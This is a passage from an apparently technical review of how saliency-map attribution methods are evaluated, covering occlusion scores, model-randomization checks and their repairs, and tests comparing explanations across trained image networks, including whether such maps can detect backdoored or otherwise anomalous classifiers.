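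They use a linear model to find the cause of the instability. For example, we reuse the input (4, 1, 0) and the weights (2, −1, 3), which give an output of 7, and alter one feature at a time. The deletion score is the sum of the outputs after each of the three changes, and lower is better. We compare setting each feature to zero with adding noise between 0 and 1, which raises each feature by 0.5 on average.

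| Order of features | Outputs with zeros | Sum | Average outputs with noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gradient times input first (1, 3, 2) | −1, −1, 0 | −2 | 8, 9.5, 9 | 26.5 |
| Highest gradient first (3, 1, 2) | 7, −1, 0 | 6 | 8.5, 9.5, 9 | 27 |
| Lowest gradient first (2, 1, 3) | 8, 0, 0 | 8 | 6.5, 7.5, 9 | 23 |

When features are replaced with zeros, gradient times input gives the best order for every linear model, as Picard and colleagues prove. When noise is added instead, the table shows that the gradient's order gets the worst possible sum and the reverse order gets the best. Picard and colleagues claim that the gradient gives the best order in this case, but their proof has a sign error. Noise with a positive average raises the output most when it is added to the feature with the highest weight, so starting with that feature makes the score worse.

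Despite the error, it is still true that no attribution method can be best for both occlusion tests, even for a model this simple. The best order for occluding features depends on both the weights and the input when the test replaces features with zeros, but only on the weights when it adds noise.

More realistic replacements, such as filling in the hidden region with an image generator, can give a good explanation a bad score. Suppose a network recognizes huskies by the snow around them, and an explanation correctly marks the snow. The generator would replace the snow with more snow, the network would still classify the picture as a husky, and the explanation would score badly. Picard and colleagues found that, in general, the replacements that removed the most information also produced the least normal images.

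As a compromise, they propose an image built separately for each network so that the inputs to the network's final layer are as close to zero as possible. This image removed more information than the other replacements while staying closer to normal images. It is harder to say whether tests using it rank attribution methods correctly, because nobody knows the correct ranking.

The ranking of methods does not always change with the kind of replacement. On one network, Møller and colleagues calculated faithfulness with noise, zeros and blurring, and the order of three methods was always Ra-NEM, RISE, Integrated Gradients. However, the gap between RISE and Integrated Gradients shrank from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blurring, and Ra-NEM had been trained on all three kinds of replacement. Changing the replacement may reverse small differences between methods but not large ones. Picard and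 colleagues ranked many more methods, so more of the differences between those methods were probably small.

Binder and colleagues claim that Guided Backpropagation and LRP are more faithful than the gradient because they did better in occlusion tests with blurred patches, but they might have done worse with another replacement. Their case against ranking by similarity score holds regardless of the occlusion results, because Theorem 1 involves no occlusion and random numbers would get a low SSIM anyway.

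## Repairs that keep the randomized network

Proposed repairs to the model-randomization check change the task the network learns, the similarity score, or the order in which the layers are randomized. All of them still compare a trained network with a randomized one, so they are more likely to improve the measurement than to answer the objection that nobody deploys a randomized network.

### Tasks where a random network's map is wrong

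Yona and Greenfeld want to run the check on tasks where a random network's map would be visibly wrong, because its map of an MNIST digit may already be correct.

They describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing influences another. The saliency map depends on the image and on whether the researcher uses the trained or the random network. The task influences what the trained network has learned and also which images the researcher tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore treat the task as a confounder, a common cause that can distort a comparison. The standard remedy is to make the comparison separately for each task and then average the results:

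Λ(x) = Σ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x), summed over the tasks t.

S(x; Mₜ) is the map that a network trained on task t produces for image x, and S(x; M′) is the map that the random network produces. P(t | x) is the probability that image x came from task t. A method fails if Λ(x) is about zero.

In their first experiment, Yona and Greenfeld added a second task to the usual one of naming the digit. They cut off the bottom half of some digits, leaving the other 50% whole, and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. They treat the two tasks as equally likely. For a whole digit, the usual task then gets a weight of 2/3 and the new one 1/3, because only half of the images in the new task are whole. For Guided Backpropagation, the difference between the maps is about zero on the usual task but large on the new one. Λ(x) is therefore about a third of the difference on the new task,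 and Guided Backpropagation passes.

The task influences how much the two maps differ, but calling this confounding is not quite right. In the check, the researcher decides which network to use and gives both networks the same image, so the task cannot influence which one is used. Either way, a failure on one task may not carry over to another.

However, the formula also makes the check much easier to pass. Λ(x) is zero only if the maps agree on every task that could have produced the image, or if the differences cancel out. A method could ignore the weights on the one task a user cares about and still pass because it responds to them on an invented task. This supports Yona and Greenfeld's suspicion that the requirement is too weak to separate methods.

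Their other experiments used images with more than one object. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. One network was trained to classify which shape, if any, had been added, and another to classify the digit. Both reached 99 percent accuracy. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and these maps looked different from the random network's.

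In the last experiment, each image combined two small ImageNet photographs. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. A ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on these pairs, reached an accuracy of about 77 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In the examples Yona and Greenfeld show, both methods highlighted only the espresso for this network. They highlighted both photographs for a ResNet-18 with random weights and for the pretrained one before fine-tuning.

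An advantage of these tasks is that we know roughly what a correct map looks like, although recognizing the baboon could help the network decide which photograph to ignore. One limitation is that the evidence consists of example pictures, without similarity scores. A bigger one is that the random networks were random in every layer. Guided Backpropagation's documented fault is that it largely ignores the later layers, and a comparison with a completely random network cannot reveal this. The experiments do show that its maps can depend on the model, but Nie and colleagues had already shown that the convolutional weights matter.

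The formula still contains the random network, so the implausibility objection still applies. But the shape classifier and the digit classifier are both trained, so their maps could be compared without using random weights.

### Images and text

The data matter as well as the task. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues ran a top-down cascade on an Inception network for photographs and on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They computed Integrated Gradients with and without its final multiplication by the change in input.

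For photographs, removing the multiplication cut the SSIM roughly in half. From the third step of the cascade, the maps without it looked random, while the maps with it still showed the picture. For text, the median cosine similarity was close to zero with or without the multiplication. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute this to how language models represent words. BERT turns each word into a long list of numbers, and Integrated Gradients scores every number. The researchers added up these scores to get one per word, and the positive and negative scores largely cancelled.

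They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. But they used SSIM for the images and cosine similarity for the text, so the difference may come from the metrics. They also computed Spearman correlations, and the median was close to zero for both. The correlations for text varied more, as we would expect with short sentences. For a six-word sentence, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a single value of 0.5 is very weak evidence that two rankings are related.

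The paper also gives evidence of a problem with using randomized networks. Infidelity measures how badly a map predicts the change in a network's output when the input changes slightly. For Integrated Gradients on Inception, it averaged 2.8 before randomization, 0.06 with a random output layer and more than 12 million halfway through the cascade. Part of this variation must come from the size of the outputs, since infidelity grows with their square and the map can hardly have become 40 times more accurate when the output layer was randomized. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that random weights also make the network's function rougher, so summing gradients along the path approximates the true average poorly. If so, the map may change partly because the calculation has become inaccurate. They recommend taking more steps along the path or replacing the ReLU units with smoother ones. This would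 make the comparison more accurate, but it wouldn't make the randomized network more plausible.

### Averaging out the noise

Leander Weber and Sebastian Lapuschkin, two of Binder's co-authors on the critique, later helped to repair the score. Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT in a 2023 workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*, and gave a fuller account in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024).

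Smooth MPRT deals with noise in the maps. The researcher makes N copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and computes a map for every copy. She averages the maps from the trained network, averages those from the randomized network, and compares the two averages:

ρ( (e₁ + … + e_N)/N , (ê₁ + … + ê_N)/N ).

Here eᵢ is the trained network's map for copy i, êᵢ is the randomized network's map for the same copy, and ρ is a similarity score such as SSIM. Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 copies, because the results changed little beyond that.

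In the example from the discussion of Theorem 1, an unchanging pattern made up 25 percent of a map's variance, and the right-hand fraction of the SSIM was only 0.28. If the pattern is the same in all 50 copies and the noise is independent, averaging divides the noise variance by 50. The pattern then makes up about 94 percent of the variance, and the fraction rises to about 0.95. Smooth MPRT should therefore reveal an unchanged pattern that noise had hidden.

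In experiments with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the SSIM of gradient-based methods rose strongly, while that of Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺ rule barely changed. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So the noise that averaging removes seems to account for about a tenth of the gap. This weakens the claim that noise is the main reason the check separates the methods, although Hedström and colleagues randomized from the bottom up and Binder and colleagues from the top down.

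Smooth MPRT also tests a different explanation from the one a user sees. Applying it to the gradient is the same as running ordinary MPRT on SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues concede that noise may be a real property of a method, and that removing it before the test could give unrepresentative results.

*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (Göller, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The study tested 90 image networks saved at different stages of training. One of its explanation methods was CRAFT, which finds recurring patterns in a network's activations and shows where they occur in an image. CRAFT's Smooth MPRT score rose as ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, became more accurate, which means that randomization changed the explanations less when the network had learned more. If the score measured only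 dependence on what the network had learned, we would expect it to fall. Perhaps the maps from early in training were less orderly, which would lower any similarity score.

### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is and takes the relative increase after full randomization,

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e).

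The complexity ξ is the entropy of the map's histogram. The researcher sorts the map's scores into bins (100 in the experiments), and pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Then

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The entropy is 0 if all the pixels fall into one bin and greatest if they are spread evenly across the bins. Hedström and colleagues expect a random network's explanation to carry less information and so have a higher entropy, which means a higher q is better. The test needs only two maps per image, so it takes less computation than a cascade. *REPEAT* (2024), which introduces a way to estimate how uncertain an explanation is, uses Efficient MPRT for this reason and applies it to the uncertainty estimates instead of the explanations.

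For example, we can sort the pixels of an eight-pixel map into four bins. The table uses base-2 logarithms, but the base doesn't affect q.

| Map | Pixels in each bin | Entropy | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.75 | |
| Randomized: identical map | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Randomized: same scores on other pixels | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Randomized: scores spread evenly | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.14 |
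| Randomized: one bright pixel | 7, 0, 0, 1 | 0.54 | −0.69 |
| Randomized: same score everywhere | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 |

The histogram does not record where in the image the scores are. If randomization moves all the highlighted pixels from a bird to the branch under it, q can be 0, the same as if nothing had changed. The map with one bright pixel may also differ completely from the trained network's map, yet its q is negative. So q is a poor measure of whether a map depends on the weights.

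The highest possible score also differs between methods. With four bins, no map can have an entropy above 2, so this method could score at most 0.14. A method whose trained map had an entropy of 1 could score up to 1. Hedström and colleagues think that dividing by the original complexity makes methods more comparable, but it also favours methods whose maps are simple before randomization. Many papers, including *REPEAT*, separately count low complexity as a virtue. A method that does well on both measures may therefore be credited twice for much the same property.

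*Playing the Network Backward* contains a case where the two scores give opposite results. LIME and KernelSHAP, which hide patches of an image and measure the output, returned constant maps for a completely random ResNet-50 because its output no longer depended on the patches. A constant map is correct for that network. The paper assigns such maps a similarity of 0 by convention, which counts as a complete change, whereas Efficient MPRT would give them −1, the lowest possible score. This problem exists only because the network is random, since a useful classifier's output would change if enough of the image were hidden.

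Low values mean different things on different tests, and it is easy to confuse them. Göller and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's values were zero or very small on the original check, Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT. They read lower values as better on all three, but on Efficient MPRT higher values are better. They also conclude that these tests do not suit Grad-CAM and suspect noise. That is not obvious, because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and fairly smooth. A similarity near zero could just mean that the maps changed, as they did when Adebayo's group tested the method.

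### Whether the new scores are better

Hedström and colleagues used both the original check and Efficient MPRT to rank ten attribution methods and a set of random numbers. They tested VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The two rankings differed considerably. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient and SmoothGrad on the original check, as Adebayo's group had found, but better than both on Efficient MPRT. No method was consistently best across the four networks.

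The random numbers are a useful control because a good test should rank them last. Efficient MPRT consistently ranked them lower than the original check did, which is an improvement. In some settings, however, ε-LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad still ranked slightly below the random numbers. These methods do use the network, so a test that ranks them below random numbers cannot be ranking methods by how much they depend on the model.

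The group also measured how reliable the three tests are. A reliable test should give nearly the same scores and the same ranking of methods after a very small change to the images or weights, and different ones after a drastic change. They combined these criteria into one number between 0 and 1 and compared the tests on four sets of methods for each of the four networks, or 16 comparisons in total. Efficient MPRT was best in nine and Smooth MPRT in seven. The original check never came first, but it beat one of the two new tests in half the comparisons.

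| | All 16 comparisons | The eight on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient MPRT | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Smooth MPRT | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Original check | 0.61 | 0.62 |

We calculated these averages from the published values, and they show a small improvement. Efficient MPRT's lead comes from the handwritten digits and clothing pictures. On ImageNet, it performs almost the same as the original check.

A reliable measure can also fail to measure the right thing. This limitation applies to *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025), a study of satellite and aerial images. It compared ten measures of explanation quality, using similar reliability tests, and found that randomization and robustness measures were more stable than the rest. Faithfulness measures depended on what replaced the hidden pixels, and localization measures were unreliable for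 classes that cover most of an image. Satellite and aerial images often contain several kinds of land and no background, so they are also less likely to cause the problem that Yona and Greenfeld found with single, centred objects.

The implausibility objection still applies to both new scores. Smooth MPRT uses the same randomized networks as the original check. Efficient MPRT compares the trained network only with a fully randomized one, which is even less like a deployed network than the partly randomized ones.

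### Starting from the bottom

Binder and colleagues suggested that randomizing from the bottom up "could exhibit different (and ecologically valid) properties". In psychology, an experiment is ecologically valid if its results carry over to ordinary conditions. Their only stated reason is that this order destroys the strong activations on which Theorem 2 depends. That is a reason to expect larger changes in the maps, but it does not make the randomized network more like one that somebody would use.

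Hedström and colleagues randomized the layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 starting from the first layer and, separately, starting from the last. Either way, ImageNet accuracy fell to about 0.1 percent, the level of guessing, as soon as one layer was random, so a network with a random first layer is no more usable than one with a random last layer.

The maps changed much more quickly when the layers were randomized from the bottom up. All methods did better, the gaps between them shrank, and even Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺ rule appeared to respond to the weights. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly. To find out why the maps changed more, the group used ε-LRP to explain an intermediate layer as well as the final output. Randomizing the first layer disrupted both explanations, whereas randomizing the last layer affected only the explanation of the output, and to a lesser degree.

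Passing the bottom-up version does not show that a method has overcome its known fault. The cat-and-dog example that we used for the z⁺ rule, with four layers of two units each, illustrates this. We replace the sharing matrix of either the top or the bottom layer with one that has rows (0.1, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.7), and leave the other three unchanged. (In a real network, a random bottom layer would change the activations above it, and with them the other matrices.)

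| Random layer | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |
| Top | (0.559, 0.441) | (0.564, 0.436) |
| Bottom | (0.183, 0.817) | (0.189, 0.811) |

The method fails the top-down check because randomizing the top layer barely changes the maps. It passes the bottom-up check at the first step because randomizing the bottom layer changes them a great deal, even though the maps for "cat" and "dog" are still almost identical to each other. The bottom-up check misses this fault, which the top-down check detects, because the maps have already changed by the time the cascade reaches the layers that distinguish the classes.

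The order in which layers are randomized should matter less for methods that only alter the input and observe the output, since a random layer anywhere can spoil the output. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* reports that the maps from one such method lost their structure as soon as one layer was random, whether the cascade started at the top or the bottom.

Something like the first step of a bottom-up cascade can happen in practice. Li and colleagues listed images with their colour channels in the wrong order as a likely failure, and this has the same effect on a network's output as rearranging the colour weights in its first layer. But rearranging trained weights is far milder than replacing them all with random numbers, and it would be easy to test attribution methods on the colour-channel fault directly.

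### Leaving out what randomization cannot change

Binder and colleagues also suggested two ways to remove unavoidable similarity from the score. One is to compare the maps only at pixels that the remaining trained layers respond to. To find these pixels, a researcher would explain the activations of the last trained layer and discard every pixel that scores zero.

In our earlier example, where the trained layers ignored half the image, this would lower the average SSIM from about 0.5 to about 0 and the rank correlation of absolute values from 0.86 to 0.

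This is harder with photographs. A trained layer may still respond very weakly to the surface of a lake, so few pixels will score exactly zero. The researcher would then need a cut-off, and the result would depend on it. She also needs an attribution method to find the ignored pixels, although the check is meant to test whether attribution methods work. And because the last trained layer changes at each step of a cascade, the set of pixels may change too, which makes it harder to compare scores across steps.

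The other suggestion is to leave out the part of the map that comes through skip connections. In our earlier two-region example, the total map ranked the first region higher both before and after randomization. The scores from the weighted route alone went from 0.4 and −0.2 to −0.3 and 0.5, which reverses the ranking and shows that the method does respond to the random weights.

But this works only for methods such as LRP that can divide a map between the two routes. RISE can't, because it observes only the output. It also works only when the researcher randomizes a single layer inside a block. A top-down cascade starts with the output layer, which no skip connection bypasses. Every route to the class score therefore passes through random weights, so there is no unchanged part to leave out.

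In the preprint, Binder and colleagues called these refinements challenging to define formally. They dropped that remark from the conference version, but acknowledged in both versions that the refinements may need adapting to each architecture. If so, the refined check would lose one of the original's main attractions, that anyone can apply it to any network in the same way. Neither refinement would make the randomized network more plausible, because both only change which parts of the maps the researcher compares.

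As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of either refinement. Zimmermann and Loho still use a top-down check that randomizes the last three layers of VGG-16. *Playing the Network Backward* cites the critique but runs the usual cascade. It compares the maps by the rank correlation of their absolute values and by the directions of their edges.

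## Comparing explanations across trained models

All the repaired checks still use the random network that Binder and colleagues object to. The alternative is to compare the maps of trained networks that might be deployed. A good attribution method should give two networks similar maps if they rely on the same things and different maps if they don't. We usually don't know what a network relies on, so researchers have to train the networks in ways that make them likely to rely on the same things, or on different ones.

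### Twelve normal networks and 24 anomalous ones

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) trained 12 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which fixes chance choices such as the starting weights. They used these 12 networks to define normal behaviour. They then collected 24 ResNet-50s with deliberate anomalies of seven kinds.

Ten of the networks have one of three kinds of "stark" anomaly, which usually lower accuracy on ordinary test images. Three networks trained on images covered in random noise reached at most 40 percent accuracy. One trained on stylized pictures, which make a network rely more on shapes than on textures, reached 60 percent. The other six were trained on images altered slightly to mislead them.

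The other 14 networks have "subtle" anomalies, which mostly affect behaviour on special images:

- Six have a backdoor. They work normally until an image contains a certain trigger pattern, and then give a class that the attacker chose.
- Four learned from photographs of which 10, 30, 50 or 100 percent had the number of the correct class printed in the bottom right corner.
- Three never saw any image of one particular class, such as backpacks.
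- One learned from photographs with blurred faces, which hurts classes such as harmonicas, because people hold them to their mouths.

Few of the subtle anomalies can be detected from accuracy. These networks therefore come close to meeting the implausibility objection, which is that a test should compare networks a user could not already tell apart.

The group tested four saliency methods (Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM). They also tested Caricatures, which are synthetic pictures that excite one layer of the network in the same way as the original image.

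### The anomaly score

For each image, the anomaly score compares the suspect network's map with the reference networks' maps:

A = (average distance from the suspect's map to the reference maps) / (average distance between two reference maps).

The distance is LPIPS, which passes two pictures through a trained image network and compares the network's internal responses to them. Denain and Steinhardt chose it because earlier work found that it agrees well with human judgements of similarity. They average the score over 50 ImageNet images and count a method as detecting an anomalous network if that network's average is higher than the average of every reference network.

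For example, suppose there are only three reference networks and one image.

| Network | Distances to the other reference maps | Average | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.9 |
| Reference 2 | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Reference 3 | 0.25, 0.30 | 0.275 | 1.1 |
| Suspect A | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Suspect B | 0.22, 0.26, 0.30 | 0.26 | 1.04 |

The average distance between two reference maps is 0.25, so suspect A scores 0.35/0.25 = 1.4. The method detects A but misses B because the third reference network scores higher than B.

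We left out each reference network's distance to itself, which the printed formula, taken literally, would count as a zero. Counting it would lower the highest reference score in the example from 1.1 to 0.73, and the method would then detect B too. With 12 reference networks, it would lower their scores by only a twelfth on average, but would still make false alarms more likely.

The anomaly score avoids one problem with the randomization check, which is that a program that drew random numbers would do very well on it. Under the anomaly score, the program's random maps would be as far from each other as they are from the suspect network's map, so the score would be about 1 and the program would detect nothing. An edge detector would also detect nothing, because it draws the same picture for every network.

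### What the methods detected

| Anomaly | Networks | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stylized training images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Printed class number | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
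| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Grad-CAM detected the same numbers of anomalies as Grad-CAM. All five methods detected nearly all the stark anomalies. The one adversarially trained network that three of them missed was trained on only extremely small alterations, so it may be close to normal. But even a useless method can detect stark anomalies. The one we constructed earlier, which draws edges for accurate networks and noise for the rest, would detect the noise-trained and stylized networks if we set its accuracy threshold to suit ImageNet.

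No method caught a missing class or blurred faces. Denain and Steinhardt made their test easy on purpose, so they regard failing it as strong evidence that a method is not sensitive enough. That conclusion seems too harsh for the missing classes. The 50 test images came from a thousand classes, so the chance that any of them showed the missing class was about 5 percent. On images of other classes, the network may work just as a normal one does, in which case a correct map would look normal too. The same applies to the backdoors, because the 50 images contained no triggers.

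### Comparison with the randomization check

Denain and Steinhardt do not compare their results with how each method does on the randomization check, so this comparison is ours. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the check, detected 67 percent of the backdoored networks and 50 percent of those trained with printed class numbers. Grad-CAM, which passes, detected 50 and 25 percent, respectively.

These percentages come from only six and four networks, so in each case the two methods differ by a single network. They also depend on the distance measure. LPIPS can use the responses of different image networks, and Denain and Steinhardt used AlexNet for their main results, then repeated the analysis with two others.

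| Method | Randomization check | Backdoors found, of 6 (AlexNet / VGG / SqueezeNet) | Printed numbers found, of 4 (AlexNet / VGG / SqueezeNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | Fails | 4 / 1 / 5 | 2 / 2 / 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | Depends on signs | 1 / 2 / 1 | 4 / 4 / 4 |
| Grad-CAM | Passes | 3 / 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

With the VGG-based distance, the order for backdoors reverses, with Grad-CAM finding three and Guided Backpropagation one. The data therefore don't show that Guided Backpropagation is better at finding faults, but they are evidence against assuming that a method that fails the randomization check will miss faults in trained networks. Over all 14 subtle anomalies, Guided Backpropagation found six, four and nine with the three distances, and Grad-CAM found four each time.

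Some of these detections may be false alarms. A thirteenth normal network, treated like the other 12, would have the highest score about one time in 13. With the VGG-based distance, Guided Backpropagation flagged one of the three networks with a missing class, which could easily be chance.

The results fit what we know about Guided Backpropagation. Its output depends little on the later layers but does depend on the convolutional weights, which a backdoor or a printed number can change during training. A network that differed from the reference networks only in its output layer would be a harder test for the method, but none of the 24 is like that.

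### Finding the images that matter

For the subtle anomalies, Denain and Steinhardt also tested localization, which means identifying the images that an anomalous network mishandles rather than only detecting that the network is anomalous. They took 40 normal images and 40 on which the anomalous network should behave unusually, such as images with the trigger, and computed an anomaly score for each. They reported the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image from the second group scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

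| Anomaly | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 1.00 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Printed class number | 0.69–0.80 | 0.42–0.85 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Missing class | 0.43–0.69 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.58–0.81 |
| Blurred faces | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The paper treats values between 0.4 and 0.6 as no different from guessing. The standard formula for 40 images of each kind gives a slightly wider range, about 0.37 to 0.63, which covers most of the results for missing classes. This failure is more serious than the failure to detect these networks, because here the images show the missing class and the network misclassifies them.

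The attribution methods found the backdoor images almost perfectly, but an engineer could find the same images by comparing predictions, because an anomalous network gives the attacker's class for such an image while the reference networks mostly give the right one. Each map explains its own network's prediction, so the maps may differ simply because they explain different classes. This is less likely to explain Guided Backpropagation's perfect score, since its maps hardly depend on the class. It may instead have detected filters that had learned to respond to the trigger.

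Grad-CAM clearly succeeded with only one missing class, the Welsh springer spaniel, where it scored 0.81 and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.69. We would expect a method that uses the top layers to have this advantage, since a network that has never seen the breed may still have learned spaniel features from other dogs. But Grad-CAM scored only 0.58 and 0.59 for the other two missing classes.

Denain and Steinhardt were surprised that localization did not improve as they printed the class number on more of the training images. The score for Integrated Gradients fell to 0.42 when every training image had a number. One possible reason is that this network had no photographs without a number in its training data, so the images the test counts as normal were unusual for it too.

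### Agreement between separately trained networks

We can also make the opposite comparison and check whether a method gives similar maps for two networks that do the same job equally well. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied both this test and the randomization check to eight methods, using one set of chest X-rays for pneumonia and another for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung.

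The group set a pass-fail cut-off for the randomization check, which Binder and colleagues had not done. They fully randomized an Inception v3 from the top down and measured the SSIM between each method's maps from before and after. A method passes if this SSIM is lower than the average SSIM between its maps for two different X-rays, meaning that randomizing the network changes the map more than switching to another X-ray does.

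The agreement test compared the saliency maps of two separately trained Inception v3 networks and counted an SSIM above 0.5 as a pass. XRAI, one of the methods in the table, builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions of the image instead of single pixels.

| Method | Randomization: pneumothorax / pneumonia | Agreement: pneumothorax / pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Fail / pass | Fail / fail |
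| SmoothGrad | Fail / pass | Fail / fail |
| Integrated Gradients | Fail / fail | Fail / fail |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Fail / pass | Fail / fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass / pass | Fail / pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Pass / pass | Fail / pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Pass / pass | Pass / pass |
| XRAI | Fail / fail | Pass / pass |

Guided Backpropagation passes the randomization check here, and the gradient fails it on one of the datasets, which is nearly the reverse of what Adebayo's group found. The cut-off may explain this, because it depends on how similar a method's maps are for different patients. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a method that draws outlines will produce similar maps for different patients and have a lenient cut-off. A noisy method's maps have little in common, so its cut-off is strict. Suppose Guided Backpropagation's maps have an SSIM of 0.5 between patients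 and 0.4 before and after randomization, while the gradient's have 0.05 and 0.08. Guided Backpropagation then passes and the gradient fails, although the gradient's maps changed far more.

A method could also pass the check even when training had not made its maps significantly better at locating disease. Arun and colleagues found no significant difference in how well Guided Backpropagation located pneumonia with trained and random weights. SmoothGrad, which also passed on that dataset, located pneumonia significantly better with random weights.

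Of the eight methods, XRAI had the highest agreement between the two trained networks (an SSIM of 0.64 for pneumothorax and 0.84 for pneumonia) and located the disease best, yet it failed the randomization check on both datasets. High agreement can mean that a method reliably shows what both networks use, but it can also mean that the method mostly follows the image. A plain edge detector would have an agreement of 1 because it ignores the network, so agreement between trained networks cannot replace a test of whether the map depends on the network.

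Low agreement is ambiguous too. Arun and colleagues mention that a chest tube implies a pneumothorax, because doctors insert one to treat it. If one network relies on the tube and another on the edge of the collapsed lung, a good method should produce different maps for them. The group accepts that two networks need not have the same explanation, and regards some agreement only as desirable.

### How much chance alone changes a map

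Differences between equally good networks also form the denominator of the anomaly score, so if a method's maps vary widely from seed to seed, only a large fault will stand out. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) treats this variation as a known problem, but its method for finding shortcuts, which correlates the maps of several trained models, gave stable correlations across seeds.

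Other results suggest that explanations can vary little between training seeds. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared networks that judge whether images are authentic, using ten seeds for each architecture. Grad-CAM maps were highly consistent within an architecture, and maps from LIME, which hides patches of the image, had an average correlation of about 0.85.

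However, the measured agreement depends on the score used. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) compared pairs of networks, including two ResNet-50s trained on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. Grad-CAM maps from paired networks had a high SSIM, which the paper attributes to the maps being concentrated and block-like, but their most important pixels overlapped only modestly. Averaging the gradient or Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of each image, as SmoothGrad does, made the two networks' maps agree more, even though the networks themselves were unchanged. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) made a similar comparison for language models, using explanations from 100 equally accurate versions of one model.

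### Requiring different maps for different answers

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, combined both requirements. They divided the training data into five parts and trained five networks, each on four of the parts. For each image, they compared the map from the network not trained on it with the maps from the other four. They measured the distance between two maps as 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is the Spearman correlation.

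The two networks' maps should be similar when both classify the image correctly and different when only one does. The first measure, MeGe, is 1/(1 + m), where m is the average distance between the maps when both networks are correct. The second, ReCo, uses the cut-off that best separates the distances in the two cases. It is 1 if the separation is perfect and about 0 if there is none.

For example, suppose the distances are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 when both networks are right, and 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 when only one is. The average of the first group is 0.35, so MeGe is 1/1.35 = 0.74. With a cut-off of 0.4, three of the four distances in the first group lie below it and all four in the second group lie above it, so ReCo is 0.75 + 1 − 1 = 0.75. (This is the ordinary balanced accuracy that the paper describes, although its printed formulas divide by different totals.)

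A method that ignores the network gets a perfect score on MeGe, which measures only agreement, but a ReCo of 0. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM had the highest ReCo of the seven methods, 0.64, compared with 0.15 for the gradient and 0.11 for Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation was not among the seven.

The MeGe values need more caution. With the stated distance, m cannot exceed 1, so MeGe cannot be lower than 0.5. Yet the paper gives 0.45 for the gradient and 0.46 for SmoothGrad, so Fel and colleagues must have calculated either the distance or the score differently than they describe. They also warn that multiplying by the input can raise MeGe without improving the explanation, the same problem Sundararajan and Taly found with rank correlations.

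The type of network mattered as much as the method. Fel and colleagues also trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change faster than their input. On these networks, SmoothGrad's ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.90, while Grad-CAM's rose only from 0.64 to 0.67. This moved SmoothGrad from well behind Grad-CAM to well ahead of it.

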